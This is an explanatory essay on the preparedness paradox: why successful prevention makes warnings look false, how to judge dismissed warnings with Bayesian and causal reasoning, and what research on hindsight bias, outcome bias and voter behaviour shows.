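# The preparedness paradox: judging whether a dismissed warning was wrong

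## What is the preparedness paradox, and when is a warning wrong?

The preparedness paradox is that successful prevention leaves little damage to see, so people afterward judge the danger to have been small. For example, an engineer inspects a dam and warns the town below that the dam's spillway gate is corroded and could give way in a heavy flood. The town pays for a new gate. The dam holds for the next ten years, and people begin to ask why they spent the money.

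The townspeople may be right. Perhaps the engineer mistook surface rust for something worse, and the old gate would have lasted another century. The fact that the dam held is consistent with this, but also with the new gate having saved the town. So the paradox is a reason not to conclude that a warning was wrong just because nothing happened, but it isn't evidence that the warning was right.

Juliette Kayyem, a former official of the US Department of Homeland Security, gave what is now the usual account of the paradox in an NPR interview, *'The Devil Never Sleeps' makes the case for disaster preparedness* (2022): the more people prepare, the less destruction follows, and then everyone wonders why they prepared. Kayyem's best example was the repair of computers before the year 2000 (Y2K), which Kayyem called successful "because nothing happened", but nothing would have happened if the repairs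 had been unnecessary either.

### The name and its neighbours

The phrase "preparedness paradox" is older than its present meaning. In 1949 General Omar Bradley told a US congressional subcommittee that military planners faced a "preparedness paradox" because spending too much on readiness could bankrupt the country, while spending too little would leave it without an army fit for its missions. He was describing a budget dilemma, not how people judge a danger once it has passed. As late as 2017 the consulting firm Roland Berger used the phrase to describe aerospace executives who felt best prepared for the events they could do least about. The present sense spread with COVID-19, along with close variants such as the title of a March 2020 blog post, *The Paradox of Preparation*.

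People in public health had known the idea for much longer. Simon Chapman, an Australian public health professor, wrote in the *BMJ* in 1996 that prevention "succeeds when nothing happens". He returned to that line in *The rule of rescue*, published in The Conversation, and described the people who benefit as "statistical non-victims". Unlike a surgeon's patients, the particular people whom a smoking campaign kept out of hospital can't be identified.

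The preparedness paradox differs from the "prevention paradox" in public health, which the British epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose described in 1981. Rose observed that a measure that brings much benefit to a population may offer little to each person who takes part. In the figures he used, mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000 births of bearing a child with Down's syndrome, but they had so many of the babies that they accounted for about half the cases. Mothers of 40 and over, whose risk was far higher, accounted for 13%. A programme aimed at the large low-risk group could therefore prevent many cases while doing almost nothing for any one member of it. The preparedness paradox involves misjudging how large a danger was, whereas in Rose's paradox people can be right that the benefit to each of them is small.

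People confused the two terms in 2020. The German virologist Christian Drosten, in remarks quoted by the health news site CodeBlue, said Germany's intensive-care wards were half empty because early and broad testing had helped to stop the epidemic. He called the complaint that followed, that Germany had overreacted, the "prevention paradox". He was describing the preparedness paradox but using Rose's term. Rose's own sense is still current. A 2026 paper, *Algorithmic hyperindividualisation and the transformation of vulnerability in substance use prevention*, uses it to explain why the public may give only weak support to measures that ask many people to change their behaviour to prevent comparatively few cases.

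The American sociologist Robert Merton identified how a sound warning can come to look false. *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (Merton, 1948) describes a solvent bank that fails because depositors believe a rumour that it is insolvent and withdraw their money. In a footnote, Merton named the opposite case the "suicidal prophecy", which changes people's behaviour so much that the predicted event does not occur. Most later writers call this a "self-defeating prophecy". Merton thought such effects were peculiar to human affairs, since predicting the return of Halley's comet does not alter its orbit. Similarly, forecasting a tsunami cannot stop the wave, but a forecast of deaths can defeat itself by prompting people to leave the beach.

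Merton remarked that the prophet of the bank's collapse will cite the course of events as proof of having been right from the start. When a prophecy defeats itself, the sceptic can cite events instead. Readers of the bank story know the prophet is wrong because Merton, who made the story up, tells them that the bank was solvent and would have survived for years. In real cases, people have to work out the counterfactual (what would have happened had they acted differently) from whatever evidence they can find, and most arguments over dismissed warnings are ultimately about that counterfactual.

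### The parts of a warning

A warning usually contains several claims. Suppose the engineer told the town that the gate was badly corroded and could fail, that water would reach 400 houses if it did, that the chance of this happening in the next 20 years was one in five if nothing was done, and that the town should therefore replace the gate this summer. That statement includes a hazard claim, a size, a probability, a time period, a condition and a piece of advice.

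Suppose tests on the scrapped gate show that it was weak, so the hazard claim was right. The size could still be wrong if a better map shows the water reaching 40 houses. The probability could be wrong if floods high enough to break the gate come less often than the engineer assumed, and the date could be wrong if the metal had 30 years left in it. The condition would be wrong if the dam's owner was going to lower the reservoir anyway, because the danger would then have passed without any action by the town. Even if all these claims were right, the advice could be bad because a cheap steel brace would have been enough. Conversely, replacing the gate might have been a good idea even if it was strong, because it leaked.

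A critic who shows that one part of a warning was wrong has not shown that the other parts were. For example, an analyst can be right that an enemy means to attack and wrong about the week. CIA's *Strategic Warning*, an essay on how intelligence analysts foresee attacks, describes timing as often the hardest thing to judge and cautions that signs may grow fewer just before an attack. But if a warner keeps predicting the same hazard and moves the date each time it passes, nobody can check the claim.

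A conditional warning is a claim about what will happen if people do not take a stated action. Once they take it, the outcome no longer tests the claim directly. The philosopher Maarten Boudry gave a clear example in *A strange paradox*, published in The Conversation in April 2020. On 16 March, a team at Imperial College London had published a model of the COVID-19 epidemic. The team estimated that if the virus spread unchecked, about half a million people in the UK would die and the need for intensive-care beds would reach 30 times capacity. With the best mix of milder measures, such as isolating the elderly and closing schools, the figures were 250,000 deaths and eight times capacity. Within days, the government abandoned the milder approach it had favoured and turned to distancing for the whole population and quarantine for the households of the sick.

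Neil Ferguson, the report's lead author, then lowered the expected death toll, and sceptics announced that he had admitted to being wrong. Ferguson replied that the new figure reflected the new measures, and that the estimate for an epidemic without them had not changed. The sceptics had compared an estimate that assumed the new measures with one that did not.

Boudry allows that the half-million figure could still be wrong because of a faulty assumption or a modelling error. "Unchecked" spread also differs from spread "without government orders", because frightened people stay at home before anyone tells them to. A critic of the lockdown could therefore accept the team's figure for unchecked spread and still dispute how many deaths the lockdown itself prevented. Much depends on what "if nothing is done" rules out, and warners often leave that vague.

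### Why the harm did not come

A non-event is a predicted harm that did not happen in the period the warning named. The dam's non-event could have three explanations. The old gate may have been sound, so that there was no serious hazard and the engineer raised a false alarm. Mitigation, meaning action that makes a predicted harm less likely or less severe, may have prevented the harm. Or the town may have been lucky, because the gate was weak and the contractor botched the repair, but a run of dry winters kept the water low. Examining the old gate would help to identify a false alarm. Telling prevention from luck would require examining the new gate and the flood records. These explanations can also combine, for example if the hazard was real but exaggerated and a partial repair reduced it.

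Two cases in Kayyem's interview illustrate the difference, although Kayyem draws much the same lesson from both. The 2004 tsunami killed about 250,000 people around the Indian Ocean, and officials afterwards taught people on the coast to run for high ground when the sea draws back. When another large undersea earthquake struck some years later, alarms sounded and people ran, but no tsunami came. Kayyem counts this as a success because far fewer people would have died if there had been a wave. That seems a fair judgment of the drill, but the evacuation had no effect on whether a wave came. Either the earthquake could have caused a large tsunami and by chance did not, or it was of a kind that could not have caused one. The officials who sounded the alarm had no way of knowing which.

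The other case is stronger evidence of prevention. The Japanese earthquake and tsunami of 2011 struck two nuclear plants, Fukushima and Onagawa. Kayyem says in the NPR interview that Onagawa was closer to the epicentre and was hit harder, but its operators had built for such an event and were ready to shut the plant down. Fukushima's meltdown shows what the hazard could do to a badly prepared plant. Two plants are a small sample, and they may have differed in other ways that mattered, but comparing them tells us more than Onagawa's safe shutdown would alone.

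A fourth possibility is that the harm is not yet due. If the engineer warned of harm within 20 years and only ten have passed, it is too early to call the warning refuted. Some mitigation also postpones harm without removing it. Measures that hold down an epidemic can leave most people without immunity, and the disease may return when the measures end. If a warning has no date, waiting can never prove it wrong. This protects the warner but makes the warning less useful to the people who must decide how much to spend and how soon.

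In practice, some people in the town heed the warning while others dismiss it, and the new gate protects both. If a farmer below the dam calls the engineer an alarmist and refuses to contribute, the farmer's fields still stay dry. This is spillover, in which some people's precautions protect others who took none. It lets the farmer claim good judgement because the fields stayed dry, even though the neighbours paid for the gate that protected them.

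Boudry found the same pattern in early arguments about COVID-19. Richard Epstein of the Hoover Institution, among others, cited the low death rate among known cases in South Korea and Singapore as a sign that people were overestimating the danger of the virus. Both countries had acted early and forcefully, which kept the pressure on their hospitals manageable. Boudry pointed out that the share of patients who die depends partly on hospital capacity, because a patient who needs a ventilator will most likely die if they are all in use. The sceptics had mistaken an effect of the precautions for evidence that the virus was mild. They were partly right, however, because both countries also tested very widely and found mild cases that other countries missed. Some of the difference in death rates therefore probably came from better counting rather than from lives saved.

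The argument from spillover can also be taken too far. Boudry faulted the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer for listing epidemics, including the 2009 swine flu, that killed fewer people than the authorities' worst-case estimates, without asking whether the authorities' actions had reduced the deaths. This is a fair objection to using the list as proof of overreaction, but showing that those actions did reduce deaths from swine flu would require evidence about that epidemic.

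### Correct and reasonable

A dismissal is a judgement that a warning is wrong or too weak to act on. Whether it was correct depends on the hazard itself, including facts nobody could have known at the time. A dismissal was reasonable if it was justified given the evidence people had or could easily have got, and the burden the precaution would have placed on them. The absence of harm after a warning does not settle either question. Here, a dismissal counts as vindicated only if there is other evidence that the hazard was absent or much smaller than the warner claimed.

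A dismissal can be correct without being reasonable, or the reverse. In *The Ethics of Belief*, W. K. Clifford (1877) imagined a shipowner who suspects that an old ship is unfit for sea, stifles the doubt and sends it out full of passengers. Clifford then supposed that the ship was sound and made this voyage and many more safely. He held that this would lessen the owner's guilt "not one jot"; the owner "would only have been not found out". The owner's dismissal was correct, but it was unreasonable because it was not based on any inspection of the ship.

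COVID-19 may be an example of the reverse, a judgement that was wrong but perhaps reasonable. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), the Slate Star Codex blogger Scott Alexander observed that the best forecasting institutions had missed the scale of the pandemic in mid-February 2020, and concluded that it had been really hard to predict. If so, people who failed to foresee it deserve some leniency, but dismissing a warning is different from failing to foresee a disaster. Alexander made no confident forecast either, but he began preparing half-heartedly in mid-February and advised his readers in early March to prepare too. Extra supplies cost little, so a modest chance of serious trouble is reason enough to buy them. Closing a country's schools costs far more, and someone with the same evidence in February could reasonably have bought supplies while rejecting advice to close schools.

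## What can be learned when the predicted harm does not come?

Suppose engineers warn 1,000 towns with similar dams that their dam's gate is weak, and they are right about half of them. A weak gate has an 80% chance of failing within ten years if nobody repairs it, and a new gate cuts that chance by 95%. Every town buys a new gate. With the old gates, 400 dams would have failed. With the new ones, 20 fail, so 980 are still standing after ten years. Of these, 500 never had a weak gate, and new gates saved another 380. The remaining 100 had weak gates that would have lasted anyway, because no flood was high enough to break them.

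A resident who knows only that the local dam held should therefore estimate a 51% chance (500 in 980) that there was no serious hazard, a 39% chance that the new gate prevented a failure, and a 10% chance that the town was lucky.

### The calculation

This is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It needs three numbers:

- *h* is the chance, before anyone knows the outcome, that the hazard is real.
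- *q* is the chance that a real hazard would cause the harm in the stated period if nobody acted.
- *e* is the share of that chance which mitigation removes, from 0 for a useless measure to 1 for a perfect one.

Assume too that the harm cannot happen without the hazard. The harm then has probability *hq*(1 − *e*), and the non-event has whatever is left:

*P* = 1 − *hq*(1 − *e*)

The predicted harm can fail to occur in three ways. There may have been no hazard (probability 1 − *h*), mitigation may have prevented the harm (probability *hqe*), or the hazard may have been real but would not have caused the harm even without mitigation (probability *h*(1 − *q*)). Dividing each probability by *P*, the total probability that the harm does not occur, gives that case's share of the non-events.

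| Case | *h* | *q* | *e* | No hazard | Prevented harm | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likely harm, good mitigation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 | 51% | 39% | 10% |
| Likely harm, no mitigation | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0 | 83% | 0% | 17% |
| Unlikely harm, no mitigation | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0 | 51% | 0% | 49% |

With good mitigation, the chance that the hazard was real goes from 50% before the ten years to 49% after them, so the non-event is nearly uninformative. Neither the farmer who called the engineer an alarmist nor the engineer can point to the dry fields as proof. In this calculation, a non-event can lower the probability of the hazard or leave it unchanged, but it can never raise it, because a sound gate is always at least as likely to hold as a weak one.

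If the towns do nothing and a real hazard would probably have caused harm, the non-event is much stronger evidence against the warning. The chance that the hazard was real falls from 50% to 17%. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) says that the more people believe a prophet beforehand, the less credit they give the prophet afterwards. People may behave this way, but as a rule for judging warners it is backwards, because a non-event counts more against a warner whom everyone ignored than against one whose advice people followed.

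The last case in the table is a warning of an unlikely harm. Even with no mitigation, the dam's survival raises the chance that the gate was sound only from 50% to 51%, because a weak gate would probably have survived too. One trial without harm barely tests such a warning, but many can test it better. Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* applies similar reasoning to laboratory leaks. Someone who already thinks there is a moderate chance each decade that a leak will cause a pandemic should change that estimate only slightly on learning whether COVID-19 came from a leak.

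The table treats *q* as known, but it rarely is. Suppose tests have shown that the gate is weak, but experts are evenly split between an 80% and a 5% chance that it will fail. If the town does nothing and the dam holds, the probability that the 80% estimate was right drops from 50% to 17%. So a non-event can be good evidence that a warner exaggerated, even when everyone agrees that the hazard was real.

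### How well did the mitigation work?

The engineer's supporters will want a high value of *e* in the formula, and the farmer will want a low one. If the new gates removed only 20% of the danger in the first case, the chance that there was no hazard would be 74% rather than 51%, and the chance of prevented harm would be 12% rather than 39%. Anyone who starts by assuming that the mitigation worked has therefore assumed much of what is in dispute.

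Agreeing on *e* would not end the argument either. Suppose a believer is 90% sure of the hazard, a sceptic gives it 10%, and both accept that the new gate removes 95% of the danger. After the dam holds, the believer is still almost 90% sure and the sceptic still gives the hazard almost 10%, because both had expected the dam to hold.

Measuring the effect of a public policy is much harder than testing a gate under load, as research on COVID-19 restrictions shows. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) applied two methods to the same data from the 500 US counties with the most infections between March and August 2020. One method fitted a model of transmission to each county's cases and deaths, without an untreated group for comparison. The other, difference-in-difference, compared changes in counties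 that introduced a restriction with changes over the same days in counties that did not. The first method tended to give larger effects because its estimates included the effect of precautions that people were taking voluntarily. The restrictions alone accounted for 22% of the variation in time spent at home, and adding a day-by-day trend common to all the counties raised this to 66%.

The relevant estimate of *e* depends on whether people are arguing about government orders or about the virus itself, as with the Imperial College figure for unchecked spread. Voluntary caution was partly a response to warnings about the virus, so it counts as mitigation when the argument is about the virus but not when it is about the orders. Readers of a study that correctly finds the orders did little can wrongly conclude that the virus was never very dangerous.

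More recent work has not removed the uncertainty. Müller, Padberg and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty and inconsistency of COVID-19 non-pharmaceutical intervention effects*, reanalysed Germany's official evaluation of its restrictions using nine statistical methods. They found that the size of the effects was very uncertain, and had trouble separating the effects of measures that came into force at about the same time. Backer, Klinkenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating the effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions against COVID-19 transmission in the Netherlands*, estimated the joint effect of whole sets of measures, so they did not have to separate the effect of each one. But growing immunity, new variants and the seasons still complicate the estimate.

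### Potential outcomes and the probability of necessity

Statisticians describe this difficulty using potential outcomes, the results that the same person or thing would have under each possible treatment. The dam has one potential outcome with the new gate and another with the old one, and the effect of the new gate is the difference between them. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person or thing, which Holland (1986), in *Statistics and Causal Inference*, called the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Inference."

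Holland described two ways around the problem. A scientist can assume that things behave the same way at different times, for example by testing the old gate in a laboratory and assuming it would have behaved the same way in the dam. Or a statistician can compare many dams that have new gates with many that have old ones. This gives the average effect of the new gates, but not their effect on any particular dam. Holland stressed that both approaches depend on assumptions people usually cannot test.

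Most arguments about a dismissed warning concern one particular case, so an average does not quite answer them. The computer scientist Judea Pearl defined a quantity that does, the "probability of necessity". It is the probability that an event would not have happened without some cause, given that both the cause and the event did happen. For the dam, it is the probability that the old gate would have failed, given that the town fitted a new one and the dam held. Tian and Pearl (2000), in *Probabilities of Causation*, showed that under two assumptions it equals

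(chance of no harm with mitigation − chance of no harm without it) ÷ chance of no harm with mitigation

With good gates, that is (0.98 − 0.60) ÷ 0.98, or 39%. In symbols it is *hqe*/*P*, the same as the share for prevented harm in the calculation above.

Pearl also defined a "probability of sufficiency", which in this example is the probability that a new gate would have saved a town that kept its old gate and was flooded. It equals *e*, or 95%. So a supporter who says that new gates nearly always work and a sceptic who says that this town's gate probably made no difference can both be right. Hannart and Naveau (2017), in *Probabilities of causation of climate changes*, suggest that necessity usually matters more to a judge deciding who was responsible for an event, and sufficiency more to a planner deciding what to do next.

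The formula's first assumption is that mitigation never causes the harm it is meant to prevent. If fitting a new gate can sometimes break a dam, the probability of necessity can only be placed within a range, which in the example is 39% to 41%. The upper figure applies if fitting the gates caused all 20 failures, because the new gates would then have saved all 400 dams that would otherwise have failed. The range is narrow here, but it would be wider for a riskier repair.

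The other assumption, that there is no confounding, can matter much more. It holds only if towns that repair their dams and towns that do not would face the same risk under the same treatment. Tian and Pearl use invented figures to show what can go wrong. In their example, a drug's maker is accused of causing a patient's death. In a randomised trial, 16 of every 1,000 patients given the drug die, against 14 of every 1,000 not given it. This seems to imply that the drug caused only an eighth of the deaths among people who took it. But when patients choose for themselves, half take the drug, and the death rate is 2 per 1,000 among takers and 28 per 1,000 among the others. Those 28 deaths amount to 14 per 1,000 of all patients, the same as the death rate without the drug in the trial. So everyone who would have died without the drug was among those who avoided it, and the drug must have caused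 all the deaths among those who took it.

Towns also choose whether to repair their dams, and those with the worst gates may well do so first. Analysts can use what they know about how towns make this choice. *Bounding Probabilities of Causation with Partial Causal Diagrams* (2026) shows how even incomplete knowledge of which factors influence which can narrow the range of possible answers.

None of this settles whether the town was right to buy the gate. *Shedding light on avoided disasters* proposes judging such decisions by counting "probabilistic lives saved" over the range of outcomes that could have happened, not just the one that did. It applies this method to the strengthening of schools against earthquakes in Nepal and to a cyclone evacuation in India. In the dam example, the new gate cut the chance of failure from 40% to 2%, and that reduction was its value to the town on the day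 of purchase, however much rain fell later. But a sceptic who doubts the estimates of *h*, *q* and *e* has as much reason to doubt a count of lives saved based on them.

### Evidence that can separate the explanations

Since the non-event says so little when people have acted, most of the useful evidence has to come from elsewhere.

| Evidence | How it works | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Untreated comparison groups | Harm among similar people who took no precautions suggests that the hazard was real and the precautions helped. | The groups may have faced different risks, or one group's precautions may have protected the other. |
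| Tests with protection removed | If harm returns when people drop a precaution, the precaution was probably working. | Something else may have changed at the same time, or the harm may take years to return. |
| Partial failures of protection | Harm in the places a precaution missed suggests what it held back elsewhere. | People often protect the most dangerous places first, so the missed ones may be unusually safe. |
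| Dose and response | If harm falls as protection increases, prevention is a likelier explanation. | People often add protection because the danger is growing, which can hide its effect. |
| A distinctive physical pattern | A hazard may leave traces that other causes would not produce. | The model that predicts the traces may be wrong, or the hazard may be real but small. |
| Intermediate predictions | Others can check the early steps that a warner says will lead to the harm. | The early steps may happen without the harm ever following. |

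A trial of an Ebola vaccine shows the value of a good comparison group. Transmission in the West African outbreak of 2014–2016 was already waning when researchers were ready to test vaccines, so an absence of cases among vaccinated people might have meant very little. *Designs for Vaccine Studies* (Halloran, 2024) explains that the researchers grouped the contacts of each confirmed patient, and the contacts of those contacts, into a "ring", then randomly assigned each ring to be vaccinated immediately or 21 days later. From ten days after assignment, there were no cases among people vaccinated in the immediate rings and 16 among eligible people in the delayed rings, which showed that the virus was still spreading.

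Governments can seldom assign protection at random. *Effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 transmission* (2024), a review of evidence from four countries, points out that policymakers introduced restrictions in response to case numbers. Places with strict rules could therefore have more infections than places with lax ones even if the rules worked. The same problem affects dose-response evidence, since the places with the strictest rules were often those with the worst outbreaks.

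Removing a precaution can provide a comparison that nobody had while it was in place. In 2011 the Canadian city of Calgary stopped adding fluoride to its water, and *Fluoridation cessation and oral health equity* compares the teeth of seven-year-olds there with those of children in Edmonton. Meyer, Margaritis and Mendelsohn (2018), in *Consequences of community water fluoridation cessation for Medicaid-eligible children and adolescents*, had no comparison city. They compared dental claims in Juneau, Alaska, in 2003 with claims in 2012, five years after the town stopped fluoridation, so anything else that changed in those nine years could have affected the result. A comparison city helps with this problem, but critics can still dispute how the comparison was made. McLaren, Patterson and colleagues (2017), in *Fluoridation cessation*, had to explain to critics that one of their Alberta papers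 left out a survey from 2009/2010 because it lacked the tooth-surface data that the paper analysed. A survey from before the change matters because, if a gap between two cities was already widening, the end of fluoridation can't account for all of it.

Partial failures also need care, because the part left unrepaired may not have been typical. Suppose the dam has four gates and the contractor replaces three. If the fourth then buckles in an ordinary flood, that strongly suggests the engineer was right about the others. If it holds, what that shows about the others depends on why the contractor left it, since it may have been the soundest of the four. The same question arises about computers that nobody repaired before 2000.

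Climate scientists have made the most use of physical patterns, because they have no second Earth for comparison. They run computer simulations with and without human influences and look for "fingerprints", the patterns of change that each influence would produce. The usual standard, as Hannart and Naveau describe it, is that the observed change must fit the combined effect of human and natural influences and must not fit any physically plausible explanation that leaves out important human influences. But the world without human influences exists only in the models, so an error that the models share could mislead everyone who uses them.

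Hannart and Naveau also show that the answer depends on how one defines the event. If "global warming" means any upward trend in temperature, natural causes could quite often have produced it, so the probability that human influence was necessary is moderate. If it means a trend at least as large as the one observed, natural causes would almost never have produced it, and the probability is high. People who argue about prevented harm can likewise be answering different questions, with one side asking whether the new gate prevented any flooding and the other whether it prevented the destruction of 400 houses. The same methods can also detect protection. *On the importance of tail assumptions in climate extreme event attribution* (2025) uses a measure that covers human influences that make extreme weather rarer as well as those that make it more common.

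Intermediate predictions can remain testable after mitigation. The engineer could predict that metal cut from the old gate will crack below a certain load, and anyone could test this after the town has replaced the gate. If the metal is sound, the engineer was wrong, however dry or wet the decade. If it cracks, that still doesn't prove that the gate would have failed and flooded the town. Medical researchers have a similar problem with "surrogate endpoints", early measurements such as blood pressure that stand in for later outcomes such as strokes. *Hard, harder, hardest* (2014), a paper on the statistics of these measures, argues that good ones are inherently difficult to find.

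### Spillover

Spillover is the main problem in comparing people who took precautions with people who did not. Standard methods assume that one person's outcome does not depend on how others are treated, which is often false for infectious disease. A vaccinated person who avoids infection also can't pass it on, so some of the benefit goes to neighbours who refused the vaccine.

Halloran explains the resulting effects with two populations. In population A, some people receive a vaccine, while in population B nobody does. Suppose each has 1,000 people and half of A is vaccinated. In B, 100 people fall ill. In A, 5 of the 500 vaccinated people and 20 of the 500 unvaccinated people fall ill. Someone who looks only at A will compare risks of 1% and 4% and credit the vaccine with preventing 15 cases. Comparing A with B shows that it prevented 75. The comparison within A misses most of the benefit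 because the unvaccinated people there also had a lower risk than people in B, 4% rather than 10%.

If vaccination in A stopped the disease from spreading altogether, nobody there would fall ill, and the vaccine would look useless because the two groups would have identical records. Similarly, the farmer's fields will look no different from those of neighbours who paid for the new gate, whether the gate protected all the fields or none was ever in danger.

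*Causal Estimands for Analyses of Averted and Avertible Outcomes* (Jia, Boyer and colleagues, 2025) points out that measuring the whole benefit takes at least two groups that do not interact. Most studies of COVID-19 vaccination had only one group and estimated the protection that vaccinated people received directly. Researchers often described this estimate as a minimum because they reasoned that vaccination's effects on other people could only add to it. Jia and colleagues used a simulated epidemic to show that the direct estimate of deaths averted can exceed the true total if the disease spreads more easily or becomes deadlier over time. Vaccination may delay some unvaccinated people's infections until a more dangerous period, leaving them worse off than if they had caught the disease early.

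Some precautions also push harm onto others. A wall that keeps a river out of one town can send more water into the next, so comparing the two towns would make the wall look better than it was. Researchers can sometimes avoid both problems by comparing places far enough apart, such as separate islands or river basins. When a hazard threatens the whole world at once, there may be no separate place to compare, so the case for prevention has to rest on the other kinds of evidence.

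## Why do people take the absence of disaster as proof of a false alarm?

After the dam has held for ten years, knowing that it held can distort how people in the town judge the danger of the old gate and the decision to replace it. Hindsight bias makes an outcome seem more likely in retrospect than people would have judged it beforehand. Outcome bias makes a decision look better after a good result than after a bad one, even to people who know everything the decision maker knew.

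### Hindsight bias

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated hindsight bias in a 1975 paper, *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. Participants read short accounts of little-known events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and estimated how likely each of four outcomes had been. On average, people who did not know the result gave a British victory about a 34% chance, while people who read that the British had won gave it about 57%. Reports of other outcomes also raised the estimates for those outcomes, whether or not the reports were true.

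Attempts to repeat this work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists one success, with 890 participants, and two failures, one from 2025. But psychologists have found hindsight bias in many other experiments and real-world settings, so the case for it does not depend on the 1975 paper.

Hindsight bias could lead the townspeople to think that the dam was always going to hold. With new gates, they would be nearly right, since 98% of the dams in the earlier example lasted the ten years. But they would be wrong to assume that the old gates were just as safe. Fischhoff's experiment did not involve precautions, so it doesn't show how often people make that mistake.

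### Outcome bias

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, ran five experiments in which students judged other people's decisions. In the first, 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). They rated one physician's decision to perform a heart operation that killed 8% of patients. Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when the patient died. When the researchers asked the last eight students whether outcomes should count, seven said no, but their ratings still showed outcome bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment with 692 people and found the same bias.

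Outcomes also affected whom people would trust with the next decision. In another of Baron and Hershey's experiments, students imagined a classmate drawing cards for both of them, first from a deck with an unknown mix of red and black cards and then from an ordinary deck. A red card won money. Of the 29 students who imagined two wins, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose again and one became less willing. Of the 29 who imagined two losses, three became more willing and 12 became less willing. Yet the losing classmate had made the better choice, because switching decks made sense after drawing a black card from the unknown deck but not after drawing a red one.

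Outcome bias alone does not produce the preparedness paradox. Because the dam held, the bias should make the council that bought the gate look wise, along with the farmer who refused to contribute, whose fields also stayed dry. To count the good outcome against the council, people must also believe that the dam would have held with the old gate.

Baron and Hershey tested the effect of such beliefs using gambles. A man took a guaranteed $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300, and 40 students rated his choice on a scale from −30 to 30. The average rating was 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when they learned that it would have won. Taking the $200 resembles taking a precaution, and learning that the gamble would have won is like learning that the old gate would have held. But the students knew how the gamble would have turned out, while the townspeople can only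 guess whether the old gate would have held.

A different experiment suggests that people don't always resent an unnecessary precaution. Baron and Hershey described a woman with a 5% chance of having cancer and an X-ray too inaccurate to change her treatment, so there was no good reason to order it. On the same scale, 41 students gave these average ratings:

| Physician's decision | Woman had cancer | Woman had no cancer |
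|---|---|---|
| Ordered the useless X-ray | 11.2 | 16.8 |
| Did not order it | −9.3 | −1.0 |

The physician who skipped the X-ray looked better when there was no cancer than when there was, much as someone who dismisses a warning looks better when no harm follows. But even when there was no cancer, the students much preferred the physician who ordered the X-ray.

*Consumer Evaluations of Decision Makers When Process Conflicts with Outcome* reports the experiment closest to the dam example. Participants judged the manager of a US Army Corps of Engineers dam who held back excess water instead of releasing it. The researchers varied the likelihood of rain, which made holding the water a good or bad bet, and separately varied whether heavy rain came. They found strong evidence of outcome bias. A manager who keeps a reservoir full despite a high chance of rain can therefore get credit if the weather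 stays dry.

None of these experiments tests the paradox itself. A direct test would describe a hazard and an effective repair, tell only some participants that no harm followed, and ask everyone how dangerous the hazard had been. It would also need to show that people lowered their estimates too far, since some reduction is reasonable. In the dam example, the estimate should have fallen only from 50% to 49%. Judgements of COVID-19 measures in countries with low death tolls could also provide evidence, but Drosten's complaint and Boudry's examples concern particular critics and don't show how common the error was. Related biases make it plausible that people often fall into the preparedness paradox, but there is little direct evidence that they do.

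### Near misses that make people feel safer

A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. It should worry people more than an uneventful year, but the evidence suggests they often find it reassuring. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a project manager whose decisions led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. Participants rated the manager with the near miss about as highly as the successful one, and both significantly higher than the one who failed.

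In a second set of studies, participants made decisions for a simulated Mars rover. Those who knew about earlier near misses chose a riskier course than those who did not. Dillon and Tinsley concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. The riskier choice could have been sensible if the near misses had taught them that failure was less likely than they had thought.

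How people respond to a near miss also depends on how they interpret it. Suppose a flood stops a foot below the top of a dam. A resident can conclude that the dam was high enough, or that another foot of water would have drowned the town. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people took more risk when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and that seeing it as a disaster that almost happened countered this effect. Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) argue in *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* that past near misses can lower people's sense of risk and so make them less likely to protect themselves.

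These experiments are good evidence that people can mistake luck for safety, but weaker evidence about how they judge mitigation, because chance prevents the harm in a near miss.

### What voters reward

Politicians have a practical reason to care whether people value prevention. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared federal disaster spending in more than 3,000 US counties with the results of presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. The spending covered both relief, such as compensation for lost crops and debris removal, and preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. The analysis allowed for lasting differences between counties and for national swings in each election.

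Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief spending. Increasing relief from $1 to $10 per person in a county raised the party's vote share there by about 0.77 percentage points, and Healy and Malhotra estimated that each extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

They also estimated what preparedness was worth. A 1% increase in spending over two election cycles was associated with 0.105% less disaster damage in the next one. Damage averaged $47 billion per cycle, so the reduction was worth about $49 million, while the spending increase cost $6.7 million. Each dollar saved about $7.37 within one cycle. Adding the savings in later cycles, with a 4% annual interest rate and projects losing 6% of their value each year, brought the total to about $15 per dollar spent.

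The $15 figure is uncertain. The standard error implies a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the savings in a single cycle. The figure is also an average, and Healy and Malhotra caution that the next project may save less if governments have already done the most urgent ones. Even so, they calculated that spending another $1 per person, or $291 million, would leave the public about $4 billion better off.

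A president who spends to win votes will spend too little on preparedness, because voters give no credit for a new gate if the dam holds but do reward relief if it fails. Healy and Malhotra found no significant effect of disaster damage on the vote, though voters may punish a president for the flood itself. Between the 1988 and 2004 election cycles, relief spending rose from $5.00 to $68.18 per person. Preparedness spending, excluding a firefighting programme aimed mostly at terrorism, fell from $1.41 to $0.53. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) told the researchers that the shift came partly because critics had focused on the agency's failures to help victims after earlier disasters.

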